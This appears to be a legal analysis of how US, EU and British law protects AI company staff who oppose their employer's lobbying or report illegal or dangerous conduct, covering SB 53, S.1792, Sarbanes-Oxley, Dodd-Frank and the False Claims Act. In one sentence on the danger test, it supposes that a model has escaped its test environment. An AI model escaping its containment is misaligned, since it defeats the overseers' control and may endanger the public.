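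The main limit on this protection concerns people who speak as part of their job. In the Ninth Circuit's *Napear v. Bonneville International Corporation* (2026), three federal judges ruled against Grant Napear, a radio host fired for a post about Black Lives Matter shortly after the police killing of George Floyd. They predicted that California's highest court would let employers limit employees' political speech when it is made in a professional capacity and affects the company's reputation. Napear had used an account named after his show, and his contract gave the station control over its public figures' personal posts.

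The September decision is not binding precedent, and few engineers have contracts like Napear's. But some AI researchers have large followings because of where they work, and the ruling gives some legal support to a company that writes a broad social media policy for them. Such a policy would also make work difficult for policy staff, whose job is to speak about bills. Napear's employer also argued that choosing its on-air talent was its own protected speech. The trial judge agreed (Midpage's *Napear v. Bonneville International*), but the appeals court did not decide the question. An AI company could make this argument more plausibly about its chief lobbyist than about a programmer.

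An employer that breaks these sections commits a misdemeanour under section 1103, and a company can face a fine of up to $5,000, which is a trivial amount for a frontier AI company. The larger risk is that the employee can also sue for damages, which might include lost stock.

Some lawyers also rely on sections 96(k) and 98.6 of the code, which Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester* describes as protecting lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the employer's premises. State appeal courts have read section 96(k) more narrowly, as a way for the Labor Commissioner to enforce rights that other laws establish, so it can support a claim but is a weak basis for one on its own.

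### New York, Connecticut and everywhere else

New York's section 201-d protects political activities outside working hours, off the employer's premises and without the employer's equipment, but it defines them narrowly as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or raising funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group. The definition does not include speaking for or against a bill. The law also excludes activity that creates a material conflict of interest with the employer's trade secrets or business interests, and a company could try to stretch this exception to cover a researcher who helps its political opponents. An employee can sue for damages and reinstatement, and the state can seek a penalty starting at $300.

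Connecticut is unusual in extending constitutional free speech protection to private workplaces. Under section 31-51q, an employer that disciplines someone for speech the First Amendment would protect from the government is liable for damages, including punitive damages. The speech must concern a public matter, as speech about AI legislation clearly does, and must not substantially interfere with the employee's work or working relationship with the employer. Interference is the company's best defence, since a public attack on its honesty may well damage that relationship. An employee who sues without substantial justification may also have to pay the company's legal costs.

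Many other states protect only voting or party membership, or nothing at all. Texas makes it a crime to cut workers' pay because of how they voted, but has no general law protecting private employees' political activity.

### One researcher, four acts

A researcher at an AI company in San Francisco, who has no management duties, might support a state AI safety bill that the company opposes.

**Criticising the company on Slack** is the least secure of the four acts. Section 7 protects a post only if it seeks support from colleagues and concerns working conditions. Even then, the company owns the system, and in *Caesars Entertainment* (2019) the Board let employers restrict their computer systems to business use, provided they do not single out section 7 messages. The General Counsel is reviewing pending cases that challenge conduct this ruling allows, according to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB General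 Counsel Issues Updated Case Handling Guidance* (2026), so she is unlikely to help employees.

California's sections 1101 and 1102 do not distinguish between politics at work and outside it, according to Plaintiff Magazine, though employers presumably have more control over the workplace. The researcher's case would probably depend on whether the company treats other employees the same way. If executives use the same channel to defend the company's position and only the critic gets a warning, the motive looks political. If the company closes every thread about legislation, the researcher has little basis for a complaint. Posts that insult colleagues or take up the working day would weaken the case further.

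California strongly protects researchers who sign a public letter as private individuals in their own time. The 37 people who contradicted their employers over SB 1047 in 2024 could probably have relied on this protection if they worked in the state. Listing the company's name beside a signature is a small risk, which a line saying that signers speak for themselves would reduce. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act might also apply, because signing with colleagues is plainly concerted activity, but only if the letter is mainly about employees' interests. If the letter calls the company's model unsafe, the company could also argue disloyalty under Jefferson Standard. California's statutes contain no disloyalty exception, although a company would probably say that it had acted to protect its reputation and not to punish a political view.

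The researcher is safest when giving to a rival PAC. Donating is a conventional political activity, needs no company time or equipment, and reveals nothing confidential. Section 7 does not protect the donation, because one person's donation is not concerted and electing candidates is not "mutual aid", but California law does. That law gave OpenAI a good reason not to punish the employees who donated against its president's super PAC, whatever its managers thought.

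**Testifying for the bill.** California's protection is again strong, but the researcher should book the day off, because Legal Aid at Work warns that an employer can discipline someone who misses work without permission to take part in politics. The researcher should also testify from public information, because none of these laws permits an employee to reveal trade secrets. A company that found an internal document in the testimony could say that it dismissed the researcher for the disclosure. OpenAI gave a similar reason, mishandling sensitive information, for its October firings. If the testimony reports a danger or a crime, whistleblower statutes may cover some disclosures that these laws do not. Section 7 could also protect the testimony if it dealt with risks to staff and the researcher spoke for colleagues too, as it protected the employee who told the Senate about hazardous waste.

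The answers would change if the researcher moved to another state, because the law of the state where an employee works usually applies, even if the company has its headquarters in California.

| Act | California | New York | Connecticut | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack criticism | Moderate; depends on equal treatment | None, since it uses company equipment | Moderate, unless it disrupts work | Section 7 only |
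| Public letter | Strong | Probably none, since a bill is not a candidate | Fairly strong, weaker if it attacks the company | Section 7 only |
| Donation to a rival PAC | Very strong | Probably strong | Strong | None |
| Testimony | Strong | Probably none | Fairly strong | Section 7 only |

Section 7 applies in all four states, and the Eastex workers were in Texas. But to rely on it, the researcher would have to connect the bill to working conditions and persuade the General Counsel to take the case. A letter about whistleblower protection might succeed, but one about the risk of human extinction almost certainly would not.

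Becoming a manager has the opposite effect, because the Act excludes supervisors and the researcher would lose section 7 protection in every state. In California, sections 1101 and 1102 would still apply, since they cover employees in general. But the company could more easily claim that a manager spoke publicly in a professional capacity, especially if the new job involved representing it to officials or the press. A manager who moved to Texas would have neither protection, so the company could dismiss them for any of the four acts.

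## Do whistleblower laws cover objections to lobbying?

Whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking or serious danger, so they rarely cover objections to lobbying, which is normally legal and at most indirectly dangerous. But an employee who reports how the company lobbies may be protected, because some lobbying methods are illegal and others hide a danger that staff may lawfully report.

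Most of these laws require only that the employee reasonably believe something is illegal or dangerous, even if that belief is wrong. For example, Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action was lawful, but California law would probably have protected an employee who reported the gift to the Federal Election Commission as a breach of the contractor ban without knowing about the restriction on it.

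### When lobbying becomes illegal

Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company that knowingly fails to correct a faulty lobbying report within 60 days of an official warning can face a civil fine of up to $200,000. A knowing and corrupt violation can bring up to five years in prison. But the reports contain little beyond spending, subjects and the offices contacted, so a company can lobby deceptively and still file an accurate report.

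Election law gives an insider more to report. It forbids donating in another person's name, as a company would if it reimbursed employees for their gifts or disguised its own through a shell corporation. It also treats spending that a super PAC coordinates with a candidate as an illegal contribution to that candidate. Outsiders can seldom prove either offence. When a watchdog group alleged that Leading the Future had hidden payments behind new Delaware corporations, only someone who had seen the instructions for those payments could have confirmed or refuted the claim. A secret gift to a 501(c)(4) is not an offence in itself, but one made specifically to influence a federal election can trigger a duty to disclose it.

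Lying to officials is less clearly illegal than most employees would expect. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes deliberate false statements to executive agencies about material facts. For Congress, it covers only administrative matters, legally required documents, and formal investigations or reviews. So a lobbyist who tells a senator's aide in an informal conversation that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, knowing that it can, has probably not broken section 1001. Saying this under oath at a hearing would be perjury.

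California law is stricter than federal law. The state's Political Reform Act forbids lobbyists from deceiving legislators or state officials about any material fact relevant to a pending bill. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A dishonest safety claim that would be legal when lobbying in Washington could therefore be illegal in Sacramento, and an employee who exposed it would be reporting a violation of law.

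### What California protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it, or testify about it before a public body holding a hearing or inquiry. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal conduct, such as a policy analyst who will not prepare a lobbying report they know is false.

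An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the company dismisses or punishes the employee within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation until the company rebuts it. A company that loses may owe back pay, damages and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

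Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law. It also lets employers act against staff who disclose trade secrets, and a document about an unreleased model may well contain them.

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, partly fills the gap in protection for employees who report dangers. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their "covered employees" may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, a threshold that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a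 covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

The act requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask a court to intervene while the case continues, and recover legal fees if they win. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees, which may give outsiders their first figures on how staff use the law.

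The main obstacle for critics of lobbying is that SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Analysts who read lobbying plans usually don't have that responsibility, and the safety researchers who do seldom see the plans. Section 1102.5 could still protect an analyst who reports a misleading statement that breaks SB 53, but neither law would protect an analyst for reporting a danger that involves no legal violation.

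### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the companion House bill, H.R.3460.

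The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work, not only AI developers. An employee of an outside lobbying firm or trade association who reports something illegal or dangerous about a client's AI could therefore claim protection against their own employer.

Whistleblowers may report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or an "AI violation". An AI violation is either a violation of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use of artificial intelligence" or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

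The bill is unusual because its danger test does not require the reporter to identify a broken law. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature. Sayidali and her co-authors give the Hugging Face break-in as an example. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen it and warned the government might have had no protection under present law, since the risk did not obviously break any statute. The employee would have had a good claim under the bill.

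The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal government employees. Courts applying it ask how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. A report that a model had already escaped its test environment would be strong on all three factors. An employee who argued that defeating a bill will make AI more dangerous in some later year would have trouble with likelihood and timing, however severe the feared harm.

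An employee who objects to lobbying might be able to rely on the words "committed during". Read literally, they would cover an illegal campaign donation that a company made while it was developing AI, though a court would probably want a closer connection between the offence and the technology.

The bill covers employees' reports to the attorney general, regulators, law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list state legislators, journalists, campaign groups or outside evaluators such as METR.

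A worker who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first. The worker would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

The bill sends a worker's initial complaint through a procedure borrowed from aviation law, which normally requires filing within 90 days of the retaliation. Someone who waited a year to complain might never reach court. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts the bill's six-year period with the three years that federal employees generally have, but the six years apply to the lawsuit, not the initial complaint.

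The bill has not passed either chamber. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects, but the bill was still pending in November, Legal 500 reported.

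Congress had not finished the defence bill by the start of December. If the bill leaves out the protections, S.1792 will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then hold both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That need not hurt S.1792, which has sponsors in both parties, and Lieu will by then be one of the House Democratic leaders.

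### What its supporters want to change

In July 2026 AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, published a list of amendments. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but think it would still leave some important witnesses unprotected.

Gitau and colleagues worry most about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The law for federal employees has no such condition. An AI worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could call almost any response adequate. They would delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself. This would help a researcher who knows what a model can do but not what managers have done about it.

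The groups would also extend the bill to breaches of state AI laws. As drafted, it would protect someone who reported that a company had broken SB 53 only if the same conduct also broke federal law or involved a serious danger. This may be the most useful amendment for critics of lobbying, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is in state law. The groups would let staff take such reports to state regulators and attorneys general.

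The proposed definition would also protect outside evaluators. An evaluator may work under a partnership with an AI company without being paid by it, so the company is not their employer under the bill. The definition would include anyone with access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. It would probably have covered the METR staff who examined OpenAI's break-in, but it would not protect a campaigner who received a lobbying memo.

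Several amendments concern pay and fear of dismissal:

- **Shares.** Self-reported figures put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as lost pay, so the amendment would name equity explicitly.
- **Visas.** A company that withdrew its sponsorship of a worker's visa because of a report would be retaliating. The worker could receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.
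- **Secrecy agreements.** The bill would make a contract unenforceable against someone who had already made a protected report. The amendment would also forbid companies to impose contracts that discourage reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports to that agency.
- **Fines.** The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue per violation, or $200 million for one with revenue of $20 billion.

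They would also copy California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. Sayidali and her co-authors describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. A presumption would have made OpenAI prove its explanation, but only if her objections counted as protected reports. An employee who objected to a lobbying campaign would face the same problem.

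The bill does not protect anyone who goes public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official channels had failed, when using them would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment, or when the danger was imminent and serious. Federal employees already have some protection of this kind, although Gitau and colleagues call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in US law. In 2011 the board that hears federal employees' appeals ordered the government to reinstate Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who had told the Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public.

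### Rival drafts in Congress

Obernolte also co-wrote a competing version, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which he released as a discussion draft in June with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It copies most of S.1792's whistleblower section, including the double back pay and the ban on forced arbitration. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, and it leaves out security vulnerabilities.

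The draft indirectly brings back the danger test by protecting any disclosure that would qualify under the law for federal employees. That law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, "gross mismanagement" and "abuse of authority". A critic might describe deceptive lobbying as an abuse of authority, but courts have used the term for officials who misuse government power. Judges would have to decide what the term means in a private company, so staff could not rely on it for protection.

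The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. It would not have affected laws of general application, so section 1102.5 would still have protected Californians. SB 53's whistleblower terms would have been more vulnerable. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office listed California's frontier safety law among those that the draft would "federalize". Even if a court had spared those terms, staff would have had fewer violations to report if the state could no longer enforce the law's other duties.

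The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. Its frontier safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, the act would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan published an outline in November that would instead keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte and Lieu's separate American Leadership in AI Act combines more than 20 earlier proposals and includes support for AI whistleblowers. Their original bill is still the better measure of whether Congress will protect people who warn about legal but dangerous conduct.

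### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. Most states protect only reports of illegality, but section 740 also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It protects former employees and contractors, and it covers reports to legislators and their staff, usually after a good-faith attempt to tell the employer first. Section 740 could therefore protect a New York researcher who warned a state legislator about a dangerous model without alleging a violation of the law, but not one who complained only that the company opposed the legislator's bill.

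The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, among others. Lobbying to weaken the act is lawful, so a report about it would not qualify for protection. However, a company can be fined for giving misleading answers to a formal request from the Commission, which supervises the largest models through its AI Office, so an employee who exposed those answers could qualify. Member states provide the protection through their own laws, and it would mainly help people employed there.

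British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or a cover-up of any of these. The crime can be under another country's law. A Google DeepMind employee in London who learned that Google had broken US election law could therefore have a claim, though a colleague in Texas probably would not. If the disclosure is about a danger, the worker must believe that harm has happened, is happening or is likely. Tribunals have read "likely" in this statute as more probable than not, which is a difficult standard for someone worried about a catastrophe they consider possible but improbable.

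### Three versions of one memo

A policy analyst at an AI company in San Francisco finds an internal memo about a state safety bill. The company is a federal contractor, and the bill's author is running for Congress.

In one version, the memo plans lawful opposition, listing the legislators lobbyists will meet, the arguments they will use and the trade association that will write a letter. No whistleblower law protects the analyst for sharing the memo, even with the attorney general, unless the analyst has good reason to think part of the plan is illegal. California's political activity law would protect the analyst if they campaigned for the bill in their own time, but it gives no right to hand over a confidential document.

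In another version, the memo tells lobbyists to assure legislators that the company's newest model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but attached test results show that it gave expert-level help. The analyst has evidence that the company may have broken SB 53 and the Political Reform Act. Section 1102.5 would protect a report to the attorney general or testimony at a legislative hearing. A private email to the bill's author is riskier, because the section mentions government agencies and public bodies holding inquiries but not individual legislators.

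The researcher who ran the tests could also use SB 53. If S.1792 became law, either of them would be protected for reporting the danger to a member of Congress, and the false assurance would be good evidence that the company had failed to respond appropriately. But S.1792 would not protect them for telling the state legislators the company had deceived. The SB 53 case would also be weaker if the company's scientists disagreed about what the tests showed, because a reasonable statement made in good faith does not violate SB 53.

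The analyst should take care with the test results, which may be trade secrets. A federal statute gives people immunity from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It does not forbid the company to fire the analyst, who would still need section 1102.5 for protection against being fired.

In the last version, the memo describes company money going through a shell corporation to a super PAC that is attacking the bill's author. This could break the bans on donating in another's name and on contributions from federal contractors. In California the analyst can safely report it to the Federal Election Commission or to prosecutors. Federal election law has no retaliation clause for private employees, so the same analyst in Texas would have very little protection. Punishing someone for giving law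 enforcement truthful information about a federal offence is a federal crime with a sentence of up to 10 years, but a prosecutor would have to bring the case.

If the memo showed only a secret gift to a 501(c)(4) for a policy campaign, the gift would probably be legal, and the analyst would be in the same position as the person who found the lawful plan. Many real disputes would be like this, including the one over the children's coalition that OpenAI funded.

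| What the memo shows | Report to a California or federal enforcement agency | Leak to a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful opposition to a bill | No protection | No protection in the US, the EU or Britain |
| Safety claims that the company's own tests contradict | Strong in California; S.1792 would protect a report of the danger in every state | None in the US; possible in the EU and Britain |
| Hidden and illegal election funding | Strong in California; weak in most other states | None in the US; possible in Britain |

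Telling a journalist is the riskiest choice in all three versions. Section 1102.5, SB 53 and S.1792 each list who may receive a report, and none includes the press. California's shield law can stop a court from holding a reporter in contempt for refusing to name the analyst, but it doesn't stop the company from dismissing the analyst if it finds out another way. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a company's lobbying, since no whistleblower law would have covered the leak of Brockman's message about Leading the Future.

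European and British law would treat the memo about test results differently. Under the EU directive, someone can go public if they reported a breach to the authorities and nothing adequate happened within the deadline, normally three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public. British law allows disclosure to the press in narrower conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have either told the employer or a regulator first or have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal must also find that going to the press was reasonable, and it would be more likely to do so if an analyst gave a reporter only the two pages about the weapon tests than if they handed over the whole lobbying plan.

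## What does whistleblowing in finance and pharmaceuticals show?

Federal laws have protected whistleblowers at banks, listed companies and drug makers for much longer than AI researchers have had any protections of their own. Some of these laws pay employees a share of the money the government recovers. Congress wrote them to catch fraud, so they help a critic of lobbying only if the company has deceived investors or cheated the government. But economists and doctors have studied what happened to the people who used them, which nobody can yet do for AI.

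### Two laws for finance

Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe is securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or any member of Congress. Employees who face retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide. They can win reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the act also covers employees of private contractors working for publicly traded companies. It might protect someone at an outside lobbying firm who reports that a publicly traded client is defrauding its shareholders.

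The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, added rewards. If someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency must pay that person between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The act also lets workers who suffer retaliation sue directly in federal court for double back pay.

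The Supreme Court narrowed this second protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him before he told the SEC. The justices unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Somers could not use Sarbanes-Oxley either, because he had missed its 180-day deadline. The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC early, even though the SEC may pay a larger award to someone who also used the company's internal channel. An employee who reports to both at once can gain Dodd-Frank's protection and still qualify for the larger award.

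Another ruling made Sarbanes-Oxley easier for whistleblowers to use. Trevor Murray wrote research for investors at the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. After he told his manager that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant his research, UBS fired him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to prove that the bank meant to retaliate. He had to show that his complaint contributed to the firing, and UBS then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. California's section 1102.5 uses much the same test. In 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial in Murray's case because the jury instructions were flawed on a different point.

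### The rule against silencing

A little-noticed SEC rule under Dodd-Frank may be the part of the law most useful to AI staff. Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblowers relied on the SEC's power over such agreements when they complained about OpenAI's exit terms in 2024.

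The SEC's latest published example is *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), a May order against the shoe retailer. Between 2020 and 2024, about 148 departing employees signed agreements with Foot Locker in return for severance pay. The agreements said they could still report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC knew of nobody the agreements had deterred and of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce the waiver. It still found a violation, because the waiver removed one of the reasons to come forward. Foot Locker paid $148,000, about $1,000 per agreement, without admitting the findings.

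So the SEC can punish a company for the wording of a contract, without evidence of an underlying fraud or a silenced employee. It took the same approach in an earlier sweep against seven public companies, described in Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*. But such cases depend on the priorities of the agency's leaders. Cases under the whistleblower rules were "notably absent" from the SEC's results for the 2025 fiscal year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) warns companies to keep checking their agreements, though it says the present commissioners may bring fewer cases.

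The rule protects only communication with the SEC. A company would not break it by stopping former staff from discussing its lobbying with a state senator or a campaign group.

### How well the SEC's programme is doing

The figures below come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The SEC's fiscal year ends on September 30.

| Fiscal year | Tips from whistleblowers | Awards | All SEC enforcement actions |
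|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

The tip totals overstate how widely the programme was used, because two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without theirs, tips rose from roughly 10,000 to 15,000, so ordinary use of the programme grew while awards shrank.

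Awards then partly recovered. Whistleblower Network News reported in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. By the end of the year, however, the SEC had paid 65 people. An award can follow a tip by several years because the SEC must first investigate, win the case and collect the money. The 2026 awards therefore mostly reflect cases that began under earlier commissioners, and the current fall in enforcement will probably reduce awards later.

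The number of cases against large companies also matters more to AI staff than the total. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) cites research showing that under 7 percent of the SEC's 235 stand-alone cases in 2026, or about 16, were against public companies and their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013. An employee with good evidence against Alphabet or Anthropic would send it to an agency that now rarely brings cases against large companies.

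### What Anthropic's listing changes for its staff

Anthropic's staff have had Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection since the company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Staff at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already had it. The act also requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to accept confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting, so an Anthropic employee who thinks the company has disguised a political payment in its books now has a formal way to tell directors.

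The listing matters most to staff outside California. Section 1102.5 already protected employees in California, and it also covers reports about securities law. An Anthropic employee in Texas had no equivalent protection for an internal report until the company listed.

In early December, OpenAI was still preparing to list. If one of its employees tells a manager that the company has misled investors, Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect them from retaliation, and since *Digital Realty*, Dodd-Frank doesn't either. Employees who report to the SEC can claim Dodd-Frank's rewards and protection, because securities law covers private sales of shares, and OpenAI has made many. Rule 21F-17 also binds the company, since the SEC has enforced it against private as well as public companies, according to Debevoise & Plimpton.

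### When political spending becomes a matter for investors

No SEC rule requires companies to tell investors what they spend on politics, and Congress has repeatedly used its spending laws to stop the agency from writing one. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. So an AI company that secretly pays for a policy campaign and says nothing about it to investors has probably not defrauded them.

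A false statement is different if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy is the clearest example. It paid about $60 million to political groups, most of it to one that the speaker of the Ohio House secretly controlled, in return for a law that rescued two nuclear plants. In 2024 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the scheme.

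Few AI company payments would be large enough to matter to investors by size alone. Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action, totaling $40 million, are small for a company of its value, but even a small payment can have costly consequences. Anthropic has assured the public that neither gift can pay for election campaigns, which keeps it from violating the ban on contributions by federal contractors. If it told shareholders the same and an employee found that executives had privately agreed to lift the restriction, the employee could reasonably believe that the company was misleading investors about a legal risk to its government business. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect the employee for reporting this to a manager, the SEC or a senator, even if the employee turned out to be wrong.

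Federal courts in California have allowed investors to sue over warnings that something might happen when it already had. Anthropic's prospectus told investors that disagreement over its political positions could hurt the business. If a major customer had already left over a lobbying campaign while the company still described such a loss as only possible, staff might have something to report. The warning also makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that its politics are immaterial to shareholders.

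None of this helps an employee whose company lobbies against a safety bill and describes its position accurately. Securities law protects investors, who may well want the bill to fail. If an engineer told the SEC that the company was lobbying for weaker rules, many shareholders would consider that lobbying good management.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The main whistleblower law in the drug industry is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or causes someone else to make one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A private person, called a relator, can file a qui tam suit on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

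The relator files the complaint under seal, so the company does not see it. The seal lasts 60 days, though a court can extend it for years, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery. If it declines, the relator can go on alone for up to 30 percent, but usually fails. Between 2009 and mid-2020 the department joined only a quarter of cases. About 90 percent of those ended in a settlement, compared with about 10 percent of the rest, according to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*.

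David Franklin's suit over Neurontin shows how the act can cover conduct that doesn't look like false billing. Franklin, a microbiologist, joined the Parke-Davis division of the drug maker Warner-Lambert in 1996 as a "medical liaison", a scientist who discusses the company's drugs with doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Neurontin only as an additional treatment for epilepsy. Doctors may prescribe a drug for other, "off-label" uses, but the company was not allowed to promote them. Franklin found that his job was to promote Neurontin for conditions such as pain and bipolar disorder, for which the evidence was weak. He left after about four months and filed a qui tam suit that summer.

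Warner-Lambert had not billed the government for these prescriptions itself, but Franklin argued that it had caused pharmacies to submit false claims. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for a drug only when the use is approved or certain medical reference works support it. Under Franklin's theory, when a salesperson persuaded a doctor to prescribe Neurontin for any other use, the company was responsible for the false claim that the pharmacy then sent to Medicaid. A federal judge accepted the theory in 2001.

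Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2004 and paid $430 million in all. The allegations also included kickbacks to doctors who prescribed the drug heavily and false statements about its safety. Franklin received about $24.6 million, eight years after he filed.

Off-label promotion, like lobbying, is a form of persuasion. The False Claims Act covered Warner-Lambert's off-label promotion because the doctors it persuaded wrote prescriptions that the government paid for. That reasoning does not extend to an AI company that misleads a legislator, because the legislator's vote does not create a claim for government payment.

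AI companies do sell to the government, though, and one that lied about a model's safety tests to win a Pentagon contract could face a qui tam suit. The False Claims Act could also cover lobbying in a narrow case. Federal purchasing rules forbid contractors to charge the government for their lobbying, so a company that hid its lobbyists' salaries in the costs it billed to an agency would be making a false claim. This applies only where the government reimburses a supplier's costs, and agencies usually pay a set price for access to a chatbot.

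### The fight over whether such suits are constitutional

Companies have argued for years that qui tam suits violate the US Constitution. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed, ruling that a relator exercises so much government power that the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers apply. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court overturned that decision in *Zafirov*, a case against a medical group. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), all three judges held that relators are not officers, as several other appeals courts had held more than 20 years earlier.

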